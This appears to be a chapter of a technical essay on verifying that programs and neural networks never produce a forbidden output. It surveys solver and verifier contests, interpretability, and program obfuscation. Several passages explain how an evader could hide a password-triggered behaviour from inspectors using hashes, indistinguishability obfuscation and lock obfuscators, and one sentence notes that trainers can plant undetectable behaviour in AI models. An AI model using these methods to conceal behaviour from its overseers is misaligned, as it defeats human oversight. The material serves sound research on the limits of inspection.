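NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many large cases are manageable. A satisfiability solver takes a long list of constraints on yes-or-no variables and looks for values that meet them all. It sets a variable, follows the consequences, and when it reaches a contradiction, records a new constraint that excludes every combination with the same fault, so it does not have to try the combinations one by one.

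In the 2025 annual contest between these programs, the main-track winner solved 327 of 400 problems (82%) within 5,000 seconds each, according to *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025). The best parallel solver solved 337 within 1,000 seconds each. In 2026 the main-track winner solved 276 problems, according to *Our FLoC 2026* (SAtRes, 2026), the news page of a research group that competes. The group's own solver solved 300 on 32 cores and 301 on 800 cores with a fifth of the time limit, so the extra cores mostly made it faster.

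The answer "no such input exists" is the valuable one for an inspector because it permanently clears the program. A main-track solver that gives this answer must also supply a proof, and Codel and colleagues list several formally verified proof checkers. An inspector could therefore use the result without trusting the solver.

The SAT Competition requires each team to submit 20 new problems, including at least ten that an old solver can't finish in a minute but the team's own solver can finish in an hour. The 82% is therefore neither the share of everyday problems that solvers can handle nor a worst-case figure. G would be too hard to meet the one-hour limit. Solvers have inverted weakened hash functions with fewer rounds of mixing, but nobody has used a solver to invert a full modern one.

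### Checking neural networks

A neural network that passes its input through a fixed number of layers is much like a circuit whose gates do arithmetic, so we can also ask whether any input in a given range makes it produce a forbidden output. Since 2020, researchers have held a yearly contest for tools that answer such questions. A tool earns points for proving that a property holds or for finding a counterexample.

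*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the regular track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. About a third of the problems involve tiny networks that classify sentences. Excluding those, it settled 91%.

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Settled by the winner |
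|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same class throughout a box around similar sentences | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Safety rules over ranges of five inputs | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | Two conditions, at every state in a bounded space | 12 of 12 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Same class after small changes to some or all pixels | 18 of 18 |
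| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same class after changes of up to 1/255 per pixel | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with mostly two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | Same class after small pixel changes | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |

When researchers first checked the collision-avoidance networks, some runs took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

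A network's size doesn't reliably predict how hard it is to verify. The winner did better on a network with 138 million parameters than on transformers with about 70,000, because transformers, the design behind today's language models, multiply and rescale their inputs in ways that are harder to bound. One other tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but this result is hard to interpret. The problem set's designers had removed nearly all the cases with counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not expose a tool that wrongly declares properties proved. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, over two million times as many as these transformers.

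The properties are also narrow. Most of them concern a small neighbourhood of one input, such as one photograph with slightly altered pixels, which is far weaker than "no input produces D". The safety certificates for control systems must hold throughout a bounded space, but those networks take only two to six input variables.

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple networks is NP-complete, using networks built from units that compute max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus a constant. One of the contest's problem sets uses the idea behind the proof to turn logical formulas into networks with a single hidden layer. For example, if a, b and c are each 0 or 1, a unit that computes max(0, c − a − b) gives 1 when the condition "a or b or not c" fails and 0 when it holds, so one unit per condition can detect any failure. To exclude inputs between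 0 and 1, the network also computes x − max(0, 2x − 1) for each input x, which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Some permitted input then makes all these quantities zero exactly when the formula has a solution. A tool that was fast on every such network could therefore be used to solve every problem in NP quickly.

Yet in 2026 four tools solved all 100 networks of this kind. Some had 100 variables, which gives about 10^30 combinations of zeros and ones. The formulas were random, and modern methods can solve random formulas of this size.

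Two other problem sets come closer to what an evader would do. In one, the designers planted counterexamples in networks so that standard searches would miss them. The winning tool found counterexamples in 45 of the 60 problems, and the third-placed tool in 7. The other set uses a program called Relusplitter, which rewrites a network to make it harder to check without changing what it does. The two best tools still settled all 120 problems in that set, with extra time for the rewritten networks, while the third-placed tool settled 78%.

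### Most programs and chosen programs

Joel David Hamkins and Alexei Miasnikov proved in 2006 that a procedure can solve the halting problem for almost all programs, if the programs are Turing machines whose tape has a left end and continues without limit to the right. Among such machines with n states, the share for which the procedure gives the correct answer approaches 100% as n grows.

A machine with randomly chosen instructions moves left or right with equal probability at each step, at least until it returns to a state it has been in before. With many states that takes a long time, and a random walk that starts at the left end of the tape will almost certainly have fallen off by then. The procedure runs the machine until it falls off, stops or repeats a state, and gives a verdict in the first two cases. Most programs are therefore easy to judge because they fall off the tape before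 doing anything useful. The proof also depends on the tape having an end.

Real data-centre jobs are not random programs, so the theorem does not give the share of them that an inspector could judge. More seriously, the share of all programs that can be judged is irrelevant when the author chooses which program to write. Most whole numbers have a small factor that is easy to find, but this does not weaken RSA encryption keys, which are made by multiplying two large primes. An evader likewise needs only one hard program, and G takes a few lines to write.

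Typical cases do matter when authors are not trying to defeat the inspector. Careless customers, people who reuse someone else's forbidden code without disguising it, and programmers with an ordinary bug do not choose programs because they are hard to inspect. A tool that settles most ordinary jobs will catch many of these people's programs and clear most of the innocent ones.

It also helps a little against evaders, by leaving a shorter list of unsettled jobs. Suppose a tool settles 94% of honest jobs, a figure borrowed from the network contest only for illustration. If 10 of 1,000 jobs come from evaders who all use programs like G, the tool settles none of those 10 and leaves about 59 of the 990 honest jobs unsettled. A job picked from the unsettled ones then has about a 14% chance of being an evader's, compared with 1% for a job picked from all 1,000. The other 86% of unsettled jobs would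 be honest work that is hard to judge, such as number theory like C or software that checks real passwords.

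## Does reading a program's code reveal more than running it?

Reading a program's code sometimes reveals far more than running it. Suppose G, the program that prints D for anyone who types the right password, stored the password itself instead of its hash. An inspector could find the password in seconds by reading the code, but one who could only run the program would have to guess among 2^128 possibilities. The real G stores only the hash, so reading its code reveals a possible trigger, but no known practical method would then reveal the password or whether one exists.

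These examples each concern a single program. To find out how much code reveals in general, theorists compare two methods that must judge the same semantic property for every program, one by reading the code and the other by running it. They have nearly settled the comparison for methods with unlimited time, but it is still an open problem when time is limited.

### With unlimited time, the code adds only a limit on size

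Hoyrup and Rojas (2014), in *On the information carried by programs about the objects they compute*, compared a machine that receives a program's text with one that receives only a table of the program's inputs and outputs, row by row. They proved that for most tasks the text is exactly as useful as the table plus one number, which can be any upper limit on the table's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. Anyone who has the code has such a limit, because the shortest program cannot be longer than that code.

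How much the limit itself is worth depends on the programs and on the task.

| Programs | Task | What the code adds to the table |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Answer yes or no | Nothing |
| Any | Confirm every yes | Nothing |
| Only those that stop on every input | Answer yes or no | Nothing |
| Only those that stop on every input | Confirm every yes | A limit on the length of the shortest equivalent program |

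The first three rows restate Rice's theorem, the Rice–Shapiro theorem and the Kreisel–Lacombe–Shoenfield–Tseitin theorem, all discussed earlier. Richard Friedberg found in 1958 that the last row is different.

His example, slightly adapted, concerns programs that take a whole number, always stop, and print either 0 or D. Such a program has Friedberg's property if it never prints D, or if the first number n for which it prints D is easy to describe, meaning that some program shorter than log₂(n) − 1 bits can print n zeros followed by D. For an n of about a million, the limit is roughly 19 bits.

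Suppose an inspector knows that the program is at most k bits long and runs it on the first 2^(k+2) numbers. If the program prints D, the inspector runs all the short programs in parallel and confirms the property if one of them prints the right sequence. If the program does not print D, the inspector can confirm the property immediately, because the program either never prints D or first prints it at a number so large that the allowance is at least k + 1 bits. In the second case, the program itself is short enough to serve as the description.

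Without a limit on length, no method can confirm the property for the program that always prints 0. The method would have to approve that program after finitely many zeros, but some other program prints the same zeros and then prints D at a later number that has no short description. The method would also approve this second program, which lacks the property.

So the code helps, but only with a contrived property and only with an impractical amount of work. For a program of 100 bytes, the inspector has to look at 2^802 outputs. The code doesn't help with the rule about D, because "never prints D" remains impossible to confirm.

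*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010) gives an argument that helps explain how a program's code could be no more useful than its length to someone who can also run the program. Suppose some method always reaches the right yes-or-no verdict by reading the code. Someone who knows only the program's length, and can run it with a time limit, can reach the same verdict as follows.

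1. List every program of that length.
2. Strike out those that behave differently from the hidden program on inputs up to length n within n steps.
3. Apply the code-reading method to each survivor, for n steps.
4. If every survivor has received the same verdict, give that verdict. Otherwise increase n and start again.

Knowing the hidden program's length makes the list finite, and every program that computes a different function eventually drops out. The remaining programs then all compute the hidden program's function, so the method must give them all the same verdict. The hidden program is always among them, so that verdict is right.

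Hoyrup and Rojas also found that the equivalence fails for an imaginary inspector who can consult an infallible source about halting. This inspector could learn from a program's code that the program will never stop, but could never establish this by watching it run, even with the same source and a limit on the program's length. In that sense the code contains more information than the table, but no ordinary procedure can extract the extra information.

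Reading B, the adding program, is better than running it, since only reading shows that B will never print anything but sums. This does not conflict with the theorem, which covers methods whose verdict depends only on the function a program computes. A sound checker that looks only at the printing instructions will approve B and reject some convoluted program that computes the same sums, so its verdict depends on the text. Reading is therefore most useful to an inspector who is allowed to treat equivalent programs differently.

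### The black-box hypothesis

An inspector with limited time can't list every program of a given length, so the argument above doesn't help in practice. In the first version of their paper (2001), Barak and colleagues asked whether something like Rice's theorem holds for circuits and fast algorithms.

Some non-trivial semantic properties of circuits can be checked quickly. For example, some circuits output 0 when every input bit is 0 and others don't, and one run settles which kind a given circuit is. Borchert and Stephan pointed this out and therefore considered only properties that depend on the number of inputs for which a circuit outputs 1. *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* continues their approach.

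Barak and colleagues kept all semantic properties but changed the definition of a trivial one. In the example, reading the gates has no advantage over running the circuit. They conjectured that whenever a fast method can settle a semantic property by reading the gates, a fast method can also settle it by running the circuit, given the circuit's size. Both methods may make random choices, as long as each is right more than two thirds of the time. Barak and colleagues called this conjecture the scaled-down Rice's theorem, and Impagliazzo and colleagues call it the black-box hypothesis.

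Nobody has proved the hypothesis that anything a fast method can tell about a circuit's behavior from its gates, a fast method can also tell by running it. A proof would be a major result because it would also prove that P ≠ NP. Suppose P = NP. Then a fast method can tell from a circuit's gates whether any input makes it output 1, so by the hypothesis, a fast method could tell this just by running the circuit. But a circuit that always outputs 0 looks the same as one that outputs 1 on a single random n-bit input until somebody tries that input, which takes about 2^n runs. The hypothesis and P = NP therefore cannot both be true.

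Reading a circuit can have a large advantage over running it only when the circuit is compact. If the smallest circuit for a function has exponentially many gates in n, reading it takes about as long as running it on all 2^n inputs. Compact circuits are the ones that matter to an inspector, since G is one.

### A version that is probably false

Barak and colleagues also considered an easier task, in which the inspector is promised that the circuit belongs to a certain set and may give any answer about circuits outside it. They showed that reading the circuit can then be far more effective than running it, if one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert.

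Any one-way function can be used to build a family of circuits whose code reveals a secret, however scrambled the code is. Given any circuit that computes the same function as a member of the family, a fast method can reconstruct the original member and so learn the secret. A fast method that can only run the circuit cannot guess one particular bit of the secret noticeably better than by tossing a coin. An inspector who knows that a circuit comes from this family can therefore find that bit quickly from the code, but not by running the circuit.

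This does not refute the hypothesis itself, because a refutation needs an inspector that is right about every circuit. Given an arbitrary circuit, an inspector could reconstruct a candidate original, but it would then have to check that the two circuits agree on every input. In general, this check is as hard as circuit satisfiability.

The version with a promise is also false if fast randomised methods exist for every problem in NP, because circuit satisfiability is then a counterexample. It can be true only if some NP problems are hard in the worst case and one-way functions do not exist, which most cryptographers think is unlikely. In practice, this means an inspector who knows what kind of program a customer is submitting, for instance because every customer starts from the same template, may learn much more from the code than the general hypothesis suggests.

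### What a counterexample would do

If the full hypothesis is false, some property is easy to judge by reading a circuit's gates but hard to judge by running the circuit. Impagliazzo and colleagues conjecture that such a property exists only if circuit satisfiability is fairly easy. They proved part of this conjecture, for properties that, for a particular reason, are hard to judge by running the circuit.

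A row of a function's table is sensitive if changing it changes whether the function has the property. For the property "never outputs 1", every row of the all-zero function is sensitive, because a single 1 anywhere destroys the property. An inspector who can only run a circuit has to try most of the sensitive rows, since any untried one might be the row that matters. A property is called a strong counterexample if a fast method can judge it from the gates even though some function with a fairly small circuit has exponentially many sensitive rows.

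We call the circuit for that function the sensitive circuit. The method that reads gates was designed for another property, but it can also determine whether a test circuit with n input bits ever outputs 1.

1. Add random extra conditions to the test circuit to make n variants. If the test circuit never outputs 1, neither does any variant. If it sometimes does, then with probability at least 1/2 some variant outputs 1 on exactly one input. Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani invented this technique in 1986.
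2. Pick n random bits and flip each variant's inputs accordingly. This moves the single input that gives 1 to a random row.
3. Combine each variant with the sensitive circuit, so that the result outputs whatever the sensitive circuit outputs, reversed on the rows where the variant outputs 1.
4. Apply the gate-reading method to the sensitive circuit and to every combination. If any verdict differs, the test circuit outputs 1 on some input.

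If the test circuit never outputs 1, each combination computes the same function as the sensitive circuit, so the verdict is the same. If one variant outputs 1 on exactly one input, its combination differs from the sensitive circuit in one random row of the truth table, and the verdict changes if that row is sensitive. When half the rows are sensitive, each attempt succeeds at least a quarter of the time, so the chance that twenty attempts all fail is at most about 0.3%.

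Properties that depend only on how many inputs give 1 always have a simple function with at least half its rows sensitive. For the property "outputs 1 on an even number of inputs", every row of every function is sensitive. For other strong counterexamples, the sensitive rows may be such a tiny share that a single attempt almost always fails, and the proof needs a further technique to raise the odds. The conclusion is then weaker, that circuits of less than exponential size would solve satisfiability, but even this would contradict a close relative of the Exponential-Time Hypothesis. The proof shows that these circuits would exist, but it doesn't give a way to find the sensitive circuit that each of them needs.

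A different construction addresses whether a circuit has an equivalent below a certain size, the circuit counterpart of Kolmogorov complexity. It adds new inputs to the test circuit and outputs 1 only when both the test circuit and a random function of the new inputs output 1. If the test circuit never outputs 1, the combined circuit always outputs 0, and a tiny circuit can compute the same thing. Otherwise, the combined circuit contains the random function, which almost certainly has no small circuit. So a fast method for spotting needlessly large circuits would solve satisfiability as well.

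Impagliazzo and colleagues asked whether their whole conjecture would follow from the sensitivity conjecture, which was then open. The sensitivity conjecture states, roughly, that any function that takes many queries to evaluate has an input with many sensitive positions. Hao Huang proved it in 2019. If a property of functions is hard to judge by running them, with all functions allowed, his theorem guarantees that some function has many sensitive rows. It doesn't guarantee that this function has a small circuit, which the construction needs, so Huang's proof does not complete the argument by itself.

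If their conjecture is right, an inspector should expect little from a general method of reading a circuit's gates. Such a method would have a large advantage over running the circuit only if satisfiability were already fairly easy to solve, which would also make much of the inspector's original problem fairly easy.

### Kinds of circuit where the answer is known

For some restricted kinds of program, it has been proved, without relying on any unproved assumption, that reading the code can reveal more than running it. Impagliazzo and colleagues give the example of read-once branching programs, which are flowcharts that check each input bit at most once on any path. Every path corresponds to a real input, because no path can require the same bit to be both 0 and 1. An inspector can therefore quickly find out whether the program ever outputs 1 by looking for a path from the start to that output.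 Someone who can only run the program may need about 2^n runs, where n is the number of input bits.

Reading the code reveals little more than running it for monotone read-once formulas, which combine inputs using only AND and OR and use each input once. Dana Angluin and colleagues showed in 1993 that a fast method can reconstruct such a formula exactly from about n² runs, where n is the number of inputs.

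Neither result covers general circuits, and a fast enough method for analyzing them would also settle an open question about what small circuits can compute. *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound* (2011), which starts by asking what distinguishes a black box from a small circuit, gives a theorem that goes back to Albert Meyer. If circuit satisfiability can be solved in "half-exponential" time, a rate of growth that becomes exponential when applied twice, then some problems solvable in exponential time have no small circuits. Nobody has proved that conclusion directly.

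### Reading a neural network

For a neural network, the code consists mostly of weights, the numbers by which the network multiplies its signals. Training sets them, so no programmer can explain what any one of them is for. Besides running the network, an inspector who has the weights can switch parts of it off, or replace their signals, and see what changes.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use such experiments to find the subnetwork responsible for a behaviour, which they call a circuit. According to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), the best evidence that this works comes from narrow behaviours, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers traced this behaviour to components that detect the repeated name, suppress it, and copy the other one.

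Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard such searches are in simple layered networks. One problem is to find the smallest subnetwork that gives the same output as the whole network on a single input. Checking a candidate takes only one run, but finding the smallest is NP-hard. If the subnetwork must match the whole network on every input, even checking a candidate is hard. They also proved that several kinds of approximate answer are intractable to find. These are again worst-case results, so some methods may still do well on the networks people actually train.

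Modest versions of the question are tractable, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a toy network to show how much the versions differ. The network takes two bits, x₁ and x₂, and has six parts. Part 1 outputs x₂, parts 2 and 3 both output x₁, parts 4 and 5 both output 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ and 0 otherwise, and part 6 always outputs 0. The network outputs 1 when an odd number of parts output 1, so its output always equals x₂.

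| Kind of minimality | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some one part breaks it | Parts 1 to 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one part breaks it | Parts 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | Parts 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller subnetwork works | Part 1 |

Parts 2 and 4 have nothing in common with part 1, yet either choice reproduces the network exactly. Two competent inspectors could therefore explain the same behaviour in entirely different ways and both be right.

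A quasi-minimal subnetwork can be found quickly. If a network's parts are removed one at a time in a fixed order, some removal must break the behaviour, because the full network reproduces it and an empty one does not. Binary search finds such a removal in about 10 checks for a network with 1,000 parts. The exhaustive method of Hadad and colleagues may need on the order of a million checks to reach a locally minimal subnetwork.

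Each check can itself take a lot of computation. Most researchers test a subnetwork on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues wanted a proof for all inputs in a small region around each example, so they placed a copy of the subnetwork beside the full network, fed both the same input, and used α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 contest, to check whether their outputs could ever differ by more than a set amount. They also checked a range of values for the signals that stand in for the switched-off parts, since a subnetwork may look sufficient when those signals are zero but fail when they take other realistic values. On image classifiers, subnetworks found by sampling stopped matching the full network after even minute changes to the input. The subnetworks Hadad and colleagues found came with proofs, though these don't cover inputs outside the chosen regions.

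The explanation a method finds can also depend on the examples used. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites earlier work in which one method for language models found markedly different subnetworks when researchers paraphrased the prompts that defined the behaviour. Other explanations seemed accurate on the examples that produced them but failed on new ones.

All these methods start from a behaviour the inspector has already seen. Given an input that makes a network produce D, the inspector can use the weights to help find which parts of the network are involved and whether similar inputs also produce D. An inspector enforcing the rule about D usually has no such input. Someone can also build a network that carries out the steps of G, and its weights would reveal no more of the password than G's code does.

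## What can program obfuscation hide from an inspector?

Program obfuscation can hide how a program works, and sometimes what it is for, but it cannot hide what the program does when someone runs it on the right input. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that the new version computes the same function but is hard to understand. Programmers have long done this by hand, renaming variables, adding useless instructions and tangling the order of the steps. An international contest rewards the most confusing program in the language C, and Barak and colleagues reprint an adapted version of the 1998 winner, which translates between text and Morse code in a few lines of nearly unreadable code. These changes slow an inspector down, but nobody can say by how much.

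Cryptographers wanted a guarantee that obfuscation would hide how a program works, mostly for legitimate uses. Someone who discovered a fast way to factor large numbers, for example, might want to sell a program that breaks RSA encryption without revealing the method. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who introduced public-key cryptography in 1976, suggested scrambling an encryption program so thoroughly that anyone could encrypt with it but nobody could work out how to decrypt.

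### The ideal obfuscator cannot exist

The strongest guarantee one could ask of obfuscation is that the scrambled code be no more useful to an inspector than black-box access, the ability to run the program without reading it. This is called virtual black-box obfuscation, which Barak and colleagues define by three conditions.

1. The scrambled program computes the same function as the original.
2. It is longer and slower by at most a fixed power.
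3. If a fast method can answer a yes-or-no question about the program from its scrambled code, a fast method can answer it about equally well by running the program, knowing only its length.

Some programs meet the third condition without any scrambling. Suppose everyone knows that a program multiplies its input by a secret number. Running it once on the input 1 reveals the number, so an inspector learns nothing more by reading the code.

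In 2001 Barak and his co-authors proved that no obfuscator meets all three conditions for every program. Their proof uses two programs and two secret strings, a and b, which can each be 128 random bits.

- The lock returns b if its input is a, and 128 zeros for any other input.
- The tester takes a program as its input, runs that program on a, and returns 1 if the result is b and 0 otherwise.

Someone who has the scrambled code of both the lock and the tester can run the tester on the lock, and it outputs 1. If we replace the lock with a dud that always returns zeros, the tester outputs 0. A single run therefore distinguishes the lock from the dud, and the person running it doesn't have to understand either program.

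Someone who can only query the two programs cannot do this. The lock behaves exactly like the dud on every input except a. The tester will run any program it receives, but it outputs 1 only if that program returns b, which the person does not know. Each query has about one chance in 2^128 of succeeding, so after a billion queries the chance of noticing any difference is still below 10^-29.

Someone who has a program's short text can give it to another program as input, which someone with only black-box access can't do. No scrambling can remove this advantage, because the scrambled lock must still return b on input a, and the scrambled tester must still run whatever program it receives.

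A small change turns the pair into one program that takes an extra input bit and acts as the lock if the bit is 0 and as the tester if it is 1. Anyone who has the code can make two copies, set the bit to 0 in one and 1 in the other, and feed the lock to the tester.

Circuits need more work because a circuit accepts inputs of one fixed length, and the scrambled circuit may be too long to fit into its own tester. Barak and colleagues therefore designed a tester that never has to take in a whole program. It gives out an encrypted copy of a. If someone sends it two encrypted bits and the name of a gate, it returns the encrypted output of that gate. If someone sends it an encrypted string that decrypts to b, it reveals a. A person who has the lock's code can work through its gates one by one, arrive at an encrypted b, and receive a in return, but a person without the code can't do this because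 they don't know the gates.

This version relies on encryption, so it assumes that one-way functions exist. The theorem holds even without that assumption, because any efficient obfuscator could be used to build a one-way function, so there can be no efficient obfuscators if one-way functions don't exist.

The impossibility remains even if the obfuscator may run for an unlimited time, has to hide only one particular bit, or may make rare errors. If factoring is hard, it also holds for circuits that have a fixed number of layers and whose gates output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1. The same techniques yield secure encryption schemes in which anyone given a program that encrypts with a secret key can extract the key from it, however scrambled the program is.

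The theorem gives an inspector little help. It rules out a method that protects every program, but an evader only has to protect their own. The programs that no obfuscator can protect are contrived, as Barak and colleagues say, and someone with a secret to keep has no reason to write one.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

The same paper proposed a weaker goal that the proof does not rule out. An indistinguishability obfuscator, or iO, guarantees that if two circuits have the same size and compute the same function, no fast method can tell their scrambled versions apart noticeably better than by guessing.

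Suppose two small circuits each take three input bits, x, y and z. One computes (x AND y) OR (x AND z) with three gates. The other computes x AND (y OR z) with two, plus a third gate that ANDs the result with itself, which makes the circuits the same size without changing the output. Both output 1 on the inputs 110, 101 and 111, and 0 on the other five. After iO, nobody can tell which of the two the author started from.

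For circuits this small, an obfuscator is easy to write. It goes through all three-gate circuits in a fixed order and outputs the first one whose truth table matches that of the input circuit. Both starting circuits produce the same output, so even an inspector with unlimited computing power could not tell which was the original. The method is impractical for larger circuits, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of gates and each candidate must be checked on all 2^n inputs.

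Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) is at least as good as any other obfuscator, by a short argument, although its guarantee seems weak. The guarantee applies only to programs that compute the same function, and for those it hides only how the author wrote them.

Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) hides everything that a rival obfuscator hides, provided the program is padded enough first. Suppose the rival turns a program P into a scrambled version R. If P is padded with useless gates until it is as long as R, the two programs have the same length and compute the same function, so their iO versions are indistinguishable. Anyone who holds R can apply iO to it, so whatever a fast method can learn from the iO version of the padded P, a fast method can also learn from R.

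Although iO is "best possible" obfuscation, it cannot hide the secrets in the impossibility proof's contrived programs, because no obfuscator can.

iO also doesn't conceal much by itself. If P = NP, iO would exist, because a fast method could find the first equivalent circuit in the list. But an inspector could then also quickly recover the password of G, the program that prints D for whoever types the right password. To keep a secret from an inspector, an author needs both iO and functions that are hard to invert.

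### What stays visible

The inspector can still run the obfuscated program on any input and see its true output. Program A, which always prints D, still prints it after obfuscation. If a program prints D on one input in a thousand, a test of 5,000 random inputs would miss it only about 0.7% of the time. Obfuscation helps an evader only when the forbidden behaviour is so rare, or depends on such a specific input, that tests would not find it.

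The length of the scrambled program also sets an upper limit on the size of the original, so a short scrambled file cannot contain a large neural network. The inspector will usually know that somebody has scrambled the code, because present methods turn tiny programs into enormous ones.

Obfuscation takes away what an inspector could learn by reading a program. Anyone who reads the adding program B can see that it prints only sums. Obfuscation doesn't change what B prints, but a sound checker that used to approve B by examining its printing instructions no longer has any to examine. Honest authors who obfuscate their programs therefore lose this easy way of showing that they are honest.

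Obfuscation can also remove hidden marks. Suppose a regime requires developers to mark dangerous software so that inspectors can recognise copies, and the mark leaves the software's function unchanged. An evader can run the marked copy through indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). The result is indistinguishable from an obfuscated copy of the unmarked original, padded to the same length. A useful mark-reader almost never finds a mark in unmarked software, so it will almost never find one in the evader's copy. Barak and colleagues used this argument to prove that efficient iO and marks of this kind cannot both exist.

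A mark that slightly changes the function might survive. A developer could make the program give an unusual output on one secret input, then obfuscate the program to hide the change. An inspector who knows the input can test any suspected copy without reading its code. This uses G's trick to help the inspector, and Barak and his co-authors thought obfuscation would probably be useful for this kind of marking.

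### Concealing what a program is for

The definition of iO covers only programs that compute the same function. It therefore doesn't guarantee that an evader can make a forbidden program look like an allowed one, because the two compute different functions.

Let the blank be a program that always prints 0, padded to G's length. If G takes 128-bit inputs, the two programs differ on only one input, the password, except with negligible probability. Elette Boyle, Kai-Min Chung and Rafael Pass proved in 2014 that if two programs differ on only a few inputs and nobody can find one of them, then the iO versions of the programs are indistinguishable. For G and the blank, the proof shows that anyone who could tell the iO versions apart could find the password by binary search.

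1. Suppose some method can tell a scrambled G from a scrambled blank.
2. Treat the possible inputs as numbers from 0 to 2^128 − 1, and pick a cutoff m.
3. Write a mixed program that behaves like G on inputs below m and like the blank on the rest. Pad all three programs to the same length.
4. If the password is below m, the mixed program computes the same function as G. Otherwise it computes the same function as the blank.
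5. Scramble the mixed program and apply the method. By the guarantee of iO, the verdict will be "G" in the one case and "blank" in the other, which reveals on which side of m the password lies.
6. Start with m in the middle and halve the remaining range each time. After 128 rounds only the password is left.

If nobody can recover the password from its hash, nobody can tell an obfuscated G from an obfuscated blank program, even with readable copies of both originals. An inspector who reads the plain G sees a line that prints D, but one who reads the version obfuscated with iO can't tell whether it contains D at all.

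When the programs differ on more inputs, there are more places to search, so the proof works only if the number of those inputs is modest. Barak and colleagues had already defined differing-inputs obfuscation, which has no such limit. It requires that whenever someone can tell two obfuscated programs apart, they can also find an input on which the originals differ. In 2014, Sanjam Garg, Craig Gentry and colleagues gave evidence that no obfuscator can meet this requirement for all programs if the inspector may have some related side information.

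For programs like G, an evader can get around the limit in another way. Suppose a program W takes a password and a request. If the hash of the password matches a stored value, W runs a forbidden program on the request. Otherwise it runs a harmless one. W and the harmless program differ on a vast number of inputs, one for every request that could follow the right password, but the following steps show that iO hides the difference.

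1. Replace the stored hash with 256 random bits. If hashes of random passwords look random, no fast method will notice, even after obfuscation.
2. Almost certainly, no 128-bit password hashes to those random bits. The forbidden part of W can then never run, so W computes the same function as the harmless program.
3. By the definition of iO, the scrambled W is now indistinguishable from the scrambled harmless program, padded to the same length.

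No fast method can detect the change made at any step, so none can distinguish the original W, with its working password, from the harmless program. In 2014, Amit Sahai and Brent Waters used the replacement in the first step to build encryption schemes from iO, and many later constructions rely on the same replacement.

W is as long as the forbidden program and the harmless one combined, so it would look oddly long for an adding program unless honest customers padded theirs too. Obfuscation protects only the code, so an operator who watches W run after a customer types the password can read the password, the request and the answer. To hide those, the customer would also have to encrypt the inputs and outputs.

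Researchers have also shown that whoever trains an AI model can plant behaviour in it that inspectors cannot find by efficient testing or, in some cases, even by reading the model's weights.

### Obfuscators for locks

G's secrets can be hidden without iO. In 2017 Daniel Wichs and Giorgos Zirdelis, and separately Rishab Goyal, Venkata Koppula and Brent Waters, showed how to obfuscate any program that applies a function f to its input, releases a message if the result equals a secret value y, and otherwise reports only that there is no match. G is such a program, in which f returns its input unchanged, y is the password and D is the message.

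These obfuscators need only one assumption, called learning with errors, which is that a large system of linear equations is hard to solve when every equation is slightly wrong. For example, with two unknowns and arithmetic modulo 17, one equation might be 3x + 5y ≈ 14. The secret values x = 4 and y = 7 actually give 13, and someone has added an error of 1. School algebra would find the unknowns if there were no errors, but nobody knows a practical method, even for a quantum computer, when there are errors and hundreds of unknowns. The main new standards for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers rest on a close relative of this assumption.

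In rough outline, the final comparison uses two matrices (grids of numbers) for each bit of f's output, one for the value 0 and one for the value 1. The matrices are random, except that the ones picked out by y add up to zero. Running the scrambled program on an input gives a disguised version of the sum of the matrices that f's output picks out. If the output is y, the sum is zero and the program releases the message. Otherwise the result looks random. Someone who cannot guess y cannot tell that any selection adds up to zero, so to them the scrambled program looks the same as one in which none does.

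The guarantee therefore depends on y being hard to guess, even for someone who knows f and the message. If it is, the code reveals only the sizes of f, y and the message. The lock from the impossibility proof is a program of this kind, so anyone can obfuscate it safely on its own. This doesn't contradict the proof, which also needs the tester.

An inspector can still see that a program contains an obfuscated lock, because the code for the lock does nothing else. If the lock were placed beside a program that adds numbers, an inspector could remove it and the program would still add correctly. Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) would combine the two so that the inspector could not tell whether there was a lock to remove.

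| Version of G | What the code reveals | What the author relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Stores the hash of the password | D, and that an input might trigger it | A hash function nobody can invert |
| Also stores D encrypted with the password | That something may be locked away, and its length | Ordinary encryption |
| Scrambled as a lock | The same, but the test applied to the input is hidden too | Learning with errors |
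| Placed inside a harmless program, then scrambled with iO | An upper limit on the program's size | iO and a suitable hash function |

### From a first candidate to well-studied assumptions

After the 2001 paper, nobody had a plausible construction of iO for general circuits until 2013, when Sanjam Garg, Craig Gentry, Shai Halevi, Mariana Raykova, Amit Sahai and Brent Waters published one. It relied on multilinear maps, which disguise numbers but still let anyone multiply many of them together and check whether the result is zero. The available multilinear maps were new, and attackers soon broke the assumptions behind the construction's security.

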